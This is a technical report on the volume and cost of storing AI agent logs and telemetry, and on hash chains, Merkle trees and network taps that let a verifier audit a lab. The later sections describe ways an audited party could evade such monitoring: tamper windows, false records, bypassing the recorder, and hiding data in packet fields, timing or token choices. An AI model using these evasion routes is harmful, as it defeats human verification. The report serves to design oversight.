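Labs do not report how many rollouts they generate, so this estimate assumes that a training run makes 1,000 updates to the model and uses 10,000 rollouts for each. If every rollout matches the earlier example of 200 steps and 1.6 MB of new text, the 10 million rollouts take up 16 TB. Ten such runs a year would produce 160 TB, more than all the new text from the example lab's researchers.

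Even this figure may be too low for a frontier lab. Generating the output in those rollouts would take only about 190 GPUs a year at the reference speed. If a lab used 20,000 of its 100,000 GPUs to generate rollouts at full speed, they would produce 17 PB of new text a year, a hundred times as much.

Saving every request in full would turn the 16 TB from one training run into 1.6 PB. Removing duplicates should save more space here than in everyday use, because attempts at the same task start from the same instructions and files. Training software also usually records the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. At four bytes each, these probabilities take as much space as the output itself, and a verifier may want them for replay.

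Restricting one kind of training does not necessarily reduce the amount to log. In August, OpenAI limited work on its Astra model to more secure environments. The following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%, but about 85% of the freed GPUs went to other models. A lab should therefore plan storage around its total number of chips rather than its current projects.

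### Machine telemetry

Telemetry is a stream of readings from machines, such as power use, temperature, memory traffic and how busy each chip is. A verifier could use it to check that the chips did about as much work as the transcripts account for.

Suppose each of the 100,000 GPUs reports 100 readings a second, for instance 100 different measurements once a second. Successive readings are usually similar, so a database can store only the changes, in perhaps 1.5 bytes per reading. The volume is then

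100,000 × 100 × 1.5 bytes = 15 MB a second,

or about 470 TB a year. Without compression, each reading might need eight bytes for the time and eight for the value, for a total of 5 PB. With the sparser readings in the earlier example of one run, 100 bytes from each GPU every ten seconds, the whole data center would produce only 32 TB.

Unlike the volume of text, the volume of telemetry hardly depends on what the agents do, because an idle GPU reports as often as a busy one. If a log covered only the lab's own researchers, detailed telemetry could easily take up more space than everything their agents read and wrote. But it would add less than 2% to the 25 PB of plain-text output from the reference data center.

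Job metadata for a million jobs a day, at 1 KB each, would add only 365 GB a year.

### How fast the answer changes

Usage is growing so quickly that an estimate for August 2026 was out of date by the autumn. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reported in its *Data Insights* in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, was doubling roughly every month. The investor Tunguz notes that the median researcher's usage was only $14 a day in late March. It reached $600 a day by mid-August, doubling about every 26 days.

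The total may be growing more slowly than the median. When late adopters start using agents, they can raise the median a lot but add little to the total, because heavy users account for most of it. OpenAI's total agent runtime was below human working time before June and reached 3.1 times that level by mid-August. This is consistent with a doubling time of about six weeks, though runtime could have doubled faster if it started well below human working time.

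If monthly doubling continued, the example lab's 8 TB a day would become almost 100 TB a day by early December. New text would rise from 90–420 GB a day to 1–5 TB a day. After a full year, usage would be 4,096 times higher and cost $8 billion a day at API prices, which is impossible.

The number of chips sets a limit much sooner. Renting the reference data center's 100,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each costs $4.8 million a day. If computing makes up only a tenth of the API price, these chips can do $48 million worth of agent work a day. The example lab's $2 million a day could then double four or five times before its researchers' agents occupied every chip. If it doubled every month from mid-August, it would reach that point around the new year.

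After that, the volume can grow only as fast as the lab's capacity to run agents. Epoch AI found that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year across the industry, while the computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold. A plan based on computing power alone would underestimate the volume of future logs.

Rapid growth also means that deleting old records saves little space. As long as the volume doubles every month, the latest month contains about as much data as all previous months combined. Cutting the retention period from a year to six months would remove less than 2% of the archive.

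### Low, middle and high cases

The low case covers the example lab's research agents at the August level, ten training runs and sparse telemetry. It assumes that one token in 90 is new text, which is the lower estimate.

The middle case assumes that 30% of the reference data center's chips generate agent text at full speed, while the others process input, train models or stand idle. It counts text from both rollouts and customers' agents, and the tool outputs they receive. The 30% is not measured, and the true volume may be well below this case for large frontier models.

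In the high case, every chip writes at full speed, the operator keeps each output token in its own 200-byte message, and the telemetry is uncompressed. New input adds 61 PB.

All three cases leave out text compression, screenshots, datasets and trained models. They also assume each input text is stored only once. Saving every request in full would add about 3,100 PB to the middle case.

| | Low | Middle | High |
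|---|---|---|---|
| Agent text per year | 0.19 PB | 25.8 PB | 1,322 PB |
| Telemetry per year | 0.03 PB | 0.5 PB | 5 PB |
| Total per year | 0.22 PB | 26 PB | 1,327 PB |
| Average per day | 0.6 TB | 72 TB | 3,600 TB |

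## The price of keeping everything

In the middle case, storing a year of complete records for the reference data center would cost about $1.3 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of the $1.75 billion a year that its 100,000 GPUs would bring in at $2 an hour each. In the high case, storage would cost nearly 4% of that revenue. The staff who run the archive and read the records can easily cost more than the storage.

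### What the drive estimate leaves out

Cankaya and colleagues use the price of hard drives to estimate the cost of storing their upper bound of 1,260 PB. A 28 TB drive cost around €500 in early 2026, so the 45,000 drives would cost €22.5 million. They estimate that this is less than 1% of the cost of a data center of this size. That is plausible, since the GPUs alone would cost $3 billion if each cost $30,000, as Baker and colleagues assume.

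The estimate covers a single copy on bare drives. An archive that has to survive drive failures or a fire needs more copies. It also needs servers, a network, electricity, cooling and free space, as well as software and staff to encrypt, index and retrieve the records.

Hard drives and flash drives had both doubled in price by September because of demand from AI data centers, according to *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* prices a 30 TB flash drive at $22,600. That is about $750 per terabyte for flash and, at the ratio in the title, $40 for hard drives. The €500 drive cost roughly half as much, at $20 per terabyte, so the same 45,000 drives would now cost about $51 million.

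Large buyers with supply contracts probably pay less. The industry-wide average price of disk space rose only 14% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *被看衰的HDD，凭什么成了AI 的“数据终点站”？* (2026). But contract prices are rising too, and by June they had risen for five quarters in a row, TechNews' *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (2026) reports.

Hard drives may be harder to obtain than to pay for. Tom's Hardware describes them as sold out through 2027, and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI infrastructure fuels rising cloud storage demand across data centres* that Seagate's customers are already trying to secure drives for 2029. Huxiu puts the 2026 shortfall at about 300,000 PB and expects no large increase in supply before 2028.

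### A formula for the yearly cost

If the volume of new records stays the same from year to year, the yearly cost of storage is

*V* × *T* × *k* × *p*

where *V* is the volume of new records per year in terabytes, *T* is the number of years the operator keeps them, *k* is the number of copies, and *p* is the yearly cost of keeping one terabyte on disk. The first two terms give the size of the archive once it is full.

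The following assumptions give a value for *p*. Apart from the drive price, they are round numbers that a reader can replace.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per TB per year |
|---|---|---|
| Drives | $40 per TB, replaced after five years | $8.00 |
| Servers, racks and network | $20 per TB, same lifetime | $4.00 |
| Failed drives | 1.5% a year | $0.60 |
| Power and cooling | 15 watts per 28 TB drive, 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.50 |
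| Total | | $13.10 |

If the operator leaves a fifth of the space free, the cost per terabyte of data rises to about $16.40. Keeping three copies raises it to roughly $50. Erasure coding gives similar protection for slightly less. For example, it can split the data into ten blocks and compute four extra ones, so that any ten of the fourteen can rebuild the original. This takes 1.4 times the space of the data at each site, or 2.8 times across two sites.

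With three copies and one year of retention, the three cases from the volume estimate cost:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records kept | 0.22 PB | 26 PB | 1,327 PB |
| 28 TB drives | 30 | 3,500 | 178,000 |
| Yearly cost | $11,000 | $1.3 million | $66 million |
| Share of GPU rental value | 0.0006% | 0.07% | 3.8% |

The original €22.5 million, spread over five years, is about $5 million a year, so the high case costs about 13 times as much. Nearly all of the difference comes from the higher drive price, the extra copies, and the servers and free space. Electricity adds little to the cost, since the 178,000 drives would draw about 2.7 megawatts, compared with 70 megawatts for the GPUs at 700 watts each.

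How the software writes the log affects the cost far more than the price of disks does. Saving every request in full would add $155 million a year to the middle case. Compressing the text sixfold, as with Guo's transcripts, would reduce its cost to about $240,000.

The formula needs a correction if volume grows by a factor of *g* each year. The archive then holds *V* × (1 + 1/*g* + 1/*g*² + …), with one term for each year of records. At the 4.6-fold growth that Epoch AI found in the capacity to run agents, six years of records take up only 28% more space than the latest year alone. Once volume levels off, the six-year archive gradually grows to six times the size of a one-year archive.

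### Flash, tape and cloud storage

The next table compares the cost of keeping the same records for a year on disks and on other kinds of storage. The cloud prices are Amazon's 2025 list prices and include the spare copies Amazon keeps. The tape price is also from 2025, and the estimate assumes that tape drives and robots cost as much as the cartridges. AI demand may have raised all of these prices since then.

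| Storage | Price | Cost per TB per year | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | $750 per TB | $620 | $16 million | $820 million |
| Ordinary cloud storage | $21 per TB per month | $250 | $6.6 million | $330 million |
| Disk | $40 per TB | $50 | $1.3 million | $66 million |
| Cloud archive | $1 per TB per month | $12 | $0.3 million | $16 million |
| Tape | $100 per 18 TB cartridge | $7 | $0.2 million | $9 million |

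The cheap options are slow, and cloud archives also charge for taking data out. At 2025 prices, keeping a petabyte in Amazon's cheapest archive costs $12,000 a year. Fetching it in bulk costs $2,500 and can take two days, and sending it over the internet costs at least another $50,000. Such an archive makes sense if auditors rarely request data, or if they work inside the same cloud.

Records kept as evidence are safer on tape, because nobody can alter a cartridge on a shelf over the network. Many labs could sensibly keep recent records on disk, older ones on tape and only the index on flash.

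### Running the archive

Records first reach intake servers, which check for missing records in the sequence, add the time, remove duplicates, compress the text, compute a hash, encrypt the result and write the copies. In the middle case, the servers receive about 0.8 GB a second, which a few machines can handle. In the high case, they receive 42 GB a second, and writing three copies requires about 500 drives writing continuously at 250 MB a second each.

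The operator also has to decide what agents do when intake breaks down. They can stop until it works again, which wastes computing time, or continue while their machines store the records temporarily. The middle case produces 72 TB of records a day, so a one-day buffer is affordable. A verifier would want a limit on how long records can stay in the buffer, since they are easier to change before they are hashed.

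Clocks also have to be synchronized, because an auditor may have to match an agent's command with the job it started on another machine. Financial regulators have the same problem. A US proposal from November 2026 would require firms to keep most trade-recording clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards and retain the synchronization logs for at least three years, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

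After intake, the software indexes the records. An entry for each step could list the run, time, model, account, storage location and hash in about 200 bytes. The middle case has about 3.2 trillion steps of 2,000 tokens each, so this index would take 645 TB and cost $400,000 a year on flash. A full-text index, which lists where each word occurs, is much larger. If it were between a fifth and half the size of the text, it would cost $3 million to $8 million a year, several times the cost of the archive's disks.

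Searching without a full-text index is often the better choice. If one processor core can scan 1 GB a second and costs 5 cents an hour, searching a petabyte of uncompressed text for a phrase costs about $14. The operator could run thousands of these searches for the price of the index, although each would take much longer than an indexed search.

Agent transcripts contain trade secrets, and those from customers' agents also contain personal data, so the archive should control who can read them. It should log every search, and it might require two people to approve the release of a transcript. Encryption keys need the same care as the records, because losing a key makes every copy unreadable. Where a data center encrypts its internal traffic, Cankaya and colleagues would have the prover store the session keys with the records so that a verifier's facility can decrypt the records later.

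Deleting records is awkward when copies sit on tapes at several sites. A common solution is to encrypt each batch with its own key and destroy that key when the retention period ends. The software must first check whether a court or an inspector has asked for any of the records, since destroying the key can't be undone.

When an auditor asks for a run, the staff check the request, look up the run in the index and, if necessary, bring the data back from tape. The software decrypts the record and checks its hash. Somebody may then have to remove personal details before the auditor sees the text. The staff may need days to handle a request for a single transcript of a few megabytes, although the machine steps take seconds.

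A full search of a petabyte archive would take 46 days if one hard drive had to read it all at 250 MB a second. But a petabyte occupies at least 36 drives, and they can finish in 31 hours if they all read at once. A larger archive has more drives, so searching it takes no longer, provided each group of drives has processors nearby.

Moving the data elsewhere takes longer. A network link of 100 gigabits a second carries a petabyte in 22 hours, the logs in the middle case in 24 days and those in the high case in more than three years. Auditors who want to search everything should therefore run their software where the records are. This also suits a prover who doesn't want the text to leave the building.

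### How long the law requires logs to last

The six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act applies to both providers and users of high-risk AI systems. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. AI research is not on the list, so the minimum is only a point of comparison for a lab's research agents. The rules were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

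Other rules set longer retention periods. The table applies some of them to the middle case, assuming steady volume, disks at $50 per terabyte and a cloud archive for cold storage.

| Rule | Period | Yearly cost in the middle case |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 6 months | $0.65 million |
| US government cloud services | 12 months active, 18 months cold | $1.8 million |
| US stock exchanges' records | 5 years | $6.5 million |
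| US brokers' records | 6 years | $7.8 million |

An agreement on AI research might need the longer periods. A forbidden experiment may be discovered only when a lab releases a model that uses the result, and by then a log kept for six months would have been deleted.

### What the Consolidated Audit Trail costs

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a useful comparison because it is a very large archive with a public budget. It records orders and trades across the US stock and options markets so that regulators can reconstruct who did what. The exchanges and a brokers' regulator run it through CAT LLC, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.

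When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it expected the archive to grow to more than 29 PB. CAT LLC projected 820 to 830 PB for 2025, according to its filing in the US Federal Register (2025). Costs exceeded the plan by a smaller factor. The initial 2025 budget was more than $248 million, compared with a 2016 estimate of $55.8 million a year, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026).

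CAT LLC later cut the 2025 budget to $188 million, including $122 million for cloud services. Storage made up between 32% and 41% of monthly cloud fees from April to September 2025. At those shares, a year of storage would cost $39 million to $50 million, or $47 to $61 per terabyte. This is close to the $50 assumed above, even though the CAT runs in a commercial cloud with discounts and keeps some data in a cheaper archive.

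The full budget is about $228 per terabyte, roughly four times the cost of storage. Much of the rest pays for processing, in which the system checks reports from many firms, corrects errors and links the events that belong to one order. Agent logs should need less processing, because they come from one operator and the harness can label every step with its run.

At the CAT's full rate, the middle case would cost $5.9 million a year, or 0.3% of the GPUs' rental value, and the high case about $300 million, or 17%. The $300 million figure is probably too high, since legal and management costs do not grow in proportion to the number of disks. For the same reason, $5.9 million may be too low.

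CAT LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026) is lower again, at $147 million, including $77.5 million for cloud services, about $50 million in operating fees and $8.9 million for lawyers. The legal bill is nearly seven times what the disks would cost in the middle case.

Personal data has been expensive for the CAT, whose system for identifying customers and their accounts cost $31 million to $33.5 million in 2025, about a sixth of the budget. An archive of customers' agent runs would have similar problems, but a log of a lab's own researchers could identify them by staff account numbers alone.

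CAT LLC also worked out what it could save by deleting data sooner than the six years the plan required:

| Data to delete | Yearly saving |
|---|---|
| Options market makers' quotes older than six months | $9.2–12.4 million |
| Other records older than three years | $8.8–12 million |
| Options price feeds older than six months | $3.7–5 million |
| Intermediate working copies older than 15 days | $1.9–2.6 million |

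Market makers, firms that continually offer to buy and sell, cancel the vast majority of their quotes. These quotes make up 98% of the events that options exchanges report, yet regulators very rarely look at them. Nobody had used the intermediate copies for regulation in five years. For agents, the equivalent would be re-sent context and the wrapping around streamed tokens.

To support the three-year limit, the filing reports that only 750 of 38,028 requests (2%) in one search tool were for trades older than that. The figure leaves out data that regulators extracted in bulk. It is also weak evidence about AI agreements, where a few old records could matter a great deal.

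In March, the SEC (2026) approved a package of changes that it expects to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. CAT LLC had argued that strict requirements left it little discretion and that larger savings needed the SEC's permission. An AI agreement could avoid some of this trouble by letting a technical body shorten retention periods without renegotiating the agreement.

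The dispute over who pays for the CAT has lasted longer. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator initially paid for everything. In 2023, the SEC approved a plan to charge brokers as well, through fees on trades. A federal appeals court struck down that approval in July 2025, and the SEC approved another funding plan in March 2026, according to CAT LLC. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, from the brokers' trade association SIFMA, argues that flaws in funding and governance led to insular decisions and large cost overruns.

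In November 2026, the SEC proposed taking over the CAT and paying for it with money from Congress. According to Legis1, several large exchanges and trading firms had supported public funding, and the SEC is accepting comments until January 25, 2027.

The same question would come up under an AI agreement. If the prover pays for the whole archive, it has a reason to keep too little, and the verifier has no reason to limit what it asks for.

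### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

Courts can override a company's retention schedule. In the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company on May 13, 2025, to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erases within 30 days.

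OpenAI objected that the order heavily burdened its engineers and conflicted with its privacy promises to users. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to preserve new logs ended on September 26, 2025.

Storage is unlikely to have been the main burden. OpenAI did not publish the volume in bytes, but the case concerned tens of billions of conversations. Fifty billion conversations of 20 KB each would fill one petabyte, which costs about $50,000 a year to keep on disk in three copies.

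Handing logs over caused a longer dispute. The publishers wanted 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, then resisted providing all of it, arguing that more than 99.99% of the conversations were unrelated to the case. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. At 20 KB per conversation, the sample would fit on a single small drive. Most of the effort went into protecting privacy and arguing about relevance.

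### The cost of staff and readers

An archive that must never lose a record needs people on call at night and on weekends. Ten engineers at $300,000 a year each would cost $3 million, more than twice the cost of the disks in the middle case. Ten full-time reviewers at $200,000 each would add $2 million. The disks and the small index bring the total to about $6.7 million a year, not far from the $5.9 million at the CAT's full rate.

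One person can read about 40 million tokens in a working year, so ten reviewers could read 1.6 GB, or about one part in 16 million of the middle case's agent text. Reading the example run of 200 steps would take one person 20 hours and cost about $2,000, while keeping it on disk for a year costs less than a hundredth of a cent.

Experienced reviewers would skip most tool outputs and read the model's reasoning and commands, which might make them several times faster. They would also need to understand AI research well enough to recognize a forbidden experiment, and people with that knowledge may cost much more than $200,000 a year.

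Language models can read far more. If a small model costs 10 cents per million tokens, reading the middle case's 6.5 quadrillion tokens once would cost about $650 million, more than a third of the GPUs' rental value. In the low case, which covers only the lab's research agents and ten training runs, it would cost less than $5 million. A lab could afford to have a cheap model read everything its research agents write, but not everything the data center produces.

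## Hash commitments: what they cost to make and what they save

Hashing a record in an agent's log takes tens of microseconds with simple software, while a model call lasts seconds. Hashes can reduce what the verifier stores to less than 1% of the log. They don't reduce what the prover stores, because it must keep the full text to answer the verifier's questions later.

### A hash chain with four records

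Take four records from an agent's run: an edit to the training code, the command that starts the job, the validation score and the command that saves the change. To build a hash chain, the software joins a fixed starting value to record 1 and hashes the two together. It then joins the result to record 2, hashes again, and continues to the end:

- *h*₁ = hash of (start, record 1)
- *h*₂ = hash of (*h*₁, record 2)
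- *h*₃ = hash of (*h*₂, record 3)
- *h*₄ = hash of (*h*₃, record 4)

The example software in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses the word "GENESIS" as the starting value.

The prover sends only *h*₄ to the verifier. Suppose the verifier asks about record 2 a year later. The prover hands over *h*₁ and records 2, 3 and 4, and the verifier recomputes *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄. If the last value matches the one received a year ago, record 2 is unchanged. If the prover had altered the command in record 2, *h*₂ and every later hash would have changed.

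The chain gives little protection against tampering if only the prover holds *h*₄. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) points out that anyone who controls the storage can change a record and then recompute the whole chain.

A chain alone also can't reveal a change to its final record, because there is no later record to check it against. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited or deleted records at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten changes and missed the one to the final record.

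### A Merkle tree with the same records

Checking one record in a long chain is slow, because the verifier has to work through everything that came after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs:

- Hash each record separately, giving A, B, C and D.
- Hash A and B together, giving AB, and C and D together, giving CD.
- Hash AB and CD together, giving the root.

The prover sends the root to the verifier. To prove that record 2 is unchanged, the prover later supplies the record and two hashes, A and CD. The verifier hashes the record to get B, combines it with A to get AB, combines that with CD, and compares the result with the root. The other three records stay private, and the proof takes only 64 bytes.

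Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a tree of 80 million records needs 27 hashes, or 864 bytes with SHA-256. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) measured about 3 KB for a log of this size, partly because their tree stores searchable labels next to the hashes. They give a size of 800 MB for the equivalent proof from a hash chain, which matches an average of 40 million records after a randomly chosen one, with a 20-byte hash for each.

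A verifier who receives a new root every day also wants to check that today's log still contains yesterday's. Without this check, a prover could abandon an old version of the log and continue from a doctored one. Crosby and Wallach designed a second kind of proof for this purpose, which took 1,200 to 2,500 bytes in their tests.

Chains and trees work well together. Bindschaedler and colleagues chain the records, build a tree over every hundred records, and then chain the trees' roots. The tree revealed the change to the final record, which the chain had not. In a real data center, each agent run could have its own chain, so thousands of runs wouldn't have to wait for one another. A tree could then combine the latest hash from every run.

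### What recording costs per event

The published measurements come from small prototypes on ordinary computers:

| Recorder | Work per record | Time per record | Test machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakrani | Hash chain | 22 µs | One 2.8 GHz server core |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Chain, tree and signed roots | 48 µs (median) | Apple computer, 16 GB of memory |
| Crosby and Wallach | Tree, no signature | 95 µs | One core of a 2.4 GHz Core 2 Duo |
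| Crosby and Wallach | Tree and signature | 570 µs | Same |
| Zhang | Tree, saved to a database | 700–1,300 µs | Intel Core i7-14700K |

Nakrani found that recording an event took 22.42 microseconds with the hash chain and 0.24 with a plain Python list. The chain is 93 times slower, but one core still records about 44,600 events a second. Hashing a few hundred bytes takes only a microsecond or two on a modern processor, so most of the time probably goes to the surrounding Python code.

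The median time per record for Bindschaedler and colleagues does not reflect a slow step. Every hundredth record closes a batch, and preparing and signing the root then takes about 30 milliseconds. Averaged over the batch, that is roughly 300 microseconds per record, six times the median. Signatures also took most of the processing time (83%) for Crosby and Wallach. Signing one root per minute instead of one per record or per hundred records removes nearly all of this time.

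The slowest recorder in the table, from *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), handles about 400 actions a second. Saving each action to disk takes most of the time. Zhang calls the recorder a "sovereignty kernel", but it runs as an ordinary program outside the operating system's kernel. Producing a proof took 19 milliseconds with 10,000 records because the software first loads every hash in the tree, which also made a test with 100,000 records impractical.

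This is a programming problem that others have fixed. Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal (2026), in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments*, found that their software was rebuilding the whole tree after every new record. After they changed it to rebuild only once per batch, it processed more than 130,000 short synthetic log entries a second on one workstation.

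None of these times would slow an agent much. In the sessions from Zhu and colleagues, the model wrote about 520 tokens per step, which takes around ten seconds at 50 tokens a second. At that rate, the example run of 200 steps would last at least 33 minutes and produce about 400 records. Recording them would take 9 milliseconds at Nakrani's speed and half a second at Zhang's. Even half a second is less than 0.03% of the run, and recording uses CPUs rather than GPUs.

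Hashes also add little to the size of the log. Records in the *Agent Flight Recorder* tests grew from 272 bytes to 512, but nearly all of the increase came from a more detailed record format. The chain and the tree added 36 bytes per record, or about 14 KB for the example run, which is less than 1% of the size of the run's text.

In the middle case, agents across the whole data center take about 100,000 steps and leave 200,000 records a second. Five cores could chain those records at Nakrani's speed, and two more could hash the 0.8 GB of text produced each second if each core handles 0.5 GB a second. At 5 cents per core-hour, the seven cores would cost about $3,000 a year.

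Checking a hash chain costs as little as making one. Nakrani verified a chain of 100,000 events in 1.21 seconds. At that rate, verifying a year of the middle case's records would take about 21,000 core-hours, or $1,100, plus the time to read the data from disk.

### Recording during the run or afterwards

A recorder can hash each record as the agent produces it or seal the complete log at the end. The format from Birkholz and colleagues supports sealing at the end, with one signature over the whole session and a separate field for the time the software generated the record. Hashing once per run takes the least computation, but anyone with access can edit the log until the recorder computes that hash, which gives them hours during an overnight run.

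Many Linux logging tools queue events before saving them, and an attacker who takes over the machine can alter the queue even if the delay is short. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) calls this delay the tamper window. The paper's recorder, Nitro, runs inside the operating system's kernel and computes a keyed code for each event immediately. It then replaces the key, so an attacker who arrives a moment later cannot produce valid codes for altered events.

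A recorder that falls behind may also lose data. In stress tests by Zhao and colleagues, an older tamper-evident system lost between 31% and 98% of its log data, while Nitro lost at most about 2%. Agents produce records far more slowly than these tests did, but if records disappear before the software hashes them, the chain over the remaining ones still looks valid. Numbering the records at their source would reveal the gaps.

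The prover in an AI agreement is a harder adversary than an intruder because it owns the machines and can feed the recorder false records from the start. A lying prover can defeat both Nakrani's design, which assumes that whoever records the events does so honestly, and Zhang's, which doesn't cover attackers with full control of the computer.

Frequent hashes still make lying harder, because the prover can no longer rewrite a project's history after an inspector asks about it. If the verifier expects a root every minute, the prover has about a minute to invent a false record, and that record must agree with everything the prover commits to later.

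Sending the roots straight to the verifier costs almost nothing. The parties may later disagree about what the prover sent, so the verifier should sign a receipt. The parties could also publish the roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that this costs $6.89 per root on Ethereum's main network and about a quarter of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it. Publishing one root per minute would cost $3.6 million a year on the main network or $1,200 a year on the cheaper one.

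No amount of hashing helps with an action that bypasses the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues list this as the first limitation of their system.

### Hashing everything that crosses the data center's edge

Cankaya and colleagues avoid relying on the prover's software by hashing the network traffic itself. Their design puts a device on every link between the data center and the outside world, just behind the gateway that removes the internet encryption. The device hashes the contents of traffic in both directions and sends the hashes to the verifier over a separate optical fiber.

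Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A passive splitter, which diverts part of the light into a second fiber, gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. The prover can then recompute the hashes to confirm that no trade secrets are leaving with them. Other splitters let the verifier check the prover's parts of the device.

Messages can be hidden in many parts of network traffic besides its contents. For example, a computer opening a connection picks a port number from about 28,000 options, and that choice can carry almost 15 bits. The device overwrites such fields with random numbers. To generate them, each side commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them, so neither controls the result. The gaps between packets could also carry a message, so the device holds packets briefly (for 10 milliseconds in one example) and releases them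 on a fixed schedule. This adds a small delay to each reply but should not reduce the number of tokens the GPUs produce.

Hashing needs little hardware. With one token per message, the reference data center sends 40 GB, or 320 gigabits, a second. Cankaya and colleagues propose hashing on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. One hashing circuit handles about 34 gigabits a second, so twelve handle about 410. They would occupy 13% of a mid-range chip that costs $4,000 or less.

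At 20 input tokens per output token, prompts add another 16 GB a second, and the device needs fourteen circuits instead of twelve. Agents could add much more if customers ran their harnesses elsewhere and re-sent the conversation at every step. At 406 cached tokens per output token, about 325 GB of re-sent context would arrive each second. Hashing it would take eight times as many circuits as the original estimate, which is still only a handful of chips. The network ports and cables would cost more than the hashing.

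Nobody has built the complete device. A Python simulation of the header-cleanup step ran at 39 megabits a second, which is thousands of times too slow, but comparable software at Google handles 37 gigabits a second on one server. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The individual parts are familiar, since stock exchanges already record trading with FPGA-based taps.

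For research agents, the main weakness is where the taps sit. If a lab runs the model, the harness and the tools in the same data center, traffic between the agent and its tools never crosses the data center's edge. The taps would record only the researcher's instructions and whatever results leave the building. The design aims to stop a prover from secretly taking out the results of hidden work, and its creators are developing further taps for the internal network.

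Some data could still leak out, because small differences between GPU calculations mean that a replay cannot always show which token the model should have chosen. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a prover could hide about 0.1 bits in each output token. At that rate, a prover running the reference data center at full speed could smuggle out a terabyte, enough for a large model, in under five days.

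### How many hashes to keep

The relative cost of a hash depends on how much data it covers. One 32-byte hash for every 200-byte message adds up to 200 PB a year, or 16% of the size of the plaintext. At $50 per terabyte, the verifier would pay $10 million a year to store it. One hash per 1,000 tokens adds up to about 200 TB, which would cost $10,000 to store.

Larger groups take more work to check, because the prover must produce everything behind a hash before the verifier can check any of it, and a replay must cover the whole group. The table shows this for the reference data center, assuming one token per message and the usual 2,000 tokens per second on each GPU.

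| One hash covers | Hashes per year | Data behind one hash | GPU time to regenerate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 200 PB | 200 bytes | 0.5 milliseconds |
| 10 tokens | 20 PB | 2 KB | 5 milliseconds |
| 1,000 tokens | 200 TB | 200 KB | 0.5 seconds |
| One second of all output | 1 GB | 40 GB | 28 hours |
| One month of all output | 384 bytes | 105 PB | 8,300 years |

The last row is an extreme example from Cankaya and colleagues. At $2 per GPU-hour, replaying the month would cost $146 million.

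The messages covered by one hash rarely line up with a single conversation. Suppose each hash covers 150 messages, each message carries one token, and the model writes two replies, of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first reply and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash begins with the remaining 40. The prover therefore needs an index of which parts of which conversations went into each hash, in the order they left the building.

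A Merkle tree removes much of the trade-off between storage and checking. The device could build one tree over the 200 million messages that leave each second and send the verifier only the root. The verifier would receive 1 GB a year, as in the fourth row of the table. The prover could then prove any one message by supplying the 200-byte message and 28 hashes, which is less than 1.1 KB instead of 40 GB. A replay would still need the earlier part of that message's conversation, but no other conversations.

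The tree must be stored or rebuilt on request. In Crosby and Wallach's prototype, it took up 13.6 GB next to a 14.0 GB log, because the records were short and each hash carried extra labels. The prototype produced 8,600 proofs a second for recent records, which were still in memory, but only 32 a second for records scattered across the disk. Even at the slower rate, 10,000 checks would take only about five minutes.

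One hash per step is a sensible choice for agent logs. A step adds about 8 KB of text, and its hash is 0.4% of that size. In the middle case, these hashes take up about 100 TB a year and cost the verifier $5,000. If each run had 200 steps and the verifier kept only one hash per run, a year's hashes would fit on one hard drive.

### Guessing what is behind a hash

Nobody can calculate the original text from a hash, but a verifier can guess a text, hash it and check whether the result matches. This works well for very short texts. If a hash covers a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the verifier can hash every token in advance and look up the answer in a 6.4 MB table.

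Longer texts quickly become safe from brute-force guessing. Cankaya and colleagues consider an attacker with one Bitcoin-mining chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second, enough to try 5.2 × 10²⁰ texts in a month. There are 200,000ⁿ possible sequences of *n* tokens, so in that time the chip can try all sequences of three tokens but not all sequences of four. A thousand such chips could not try all sequences of five tokens in a month.

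Real text is easier to guess than random tokens. If only about 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next at each point, the same chip could search all plausible sequences of almost seven tokens. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest using at least ten tokens per message, or hashing a larger group of messages together. With 100 messages per hash, guessing is infeasible even if each message contains only one token. Unpredictable details such as exact timestamps also make guessing harder, unless the verifier knows them.

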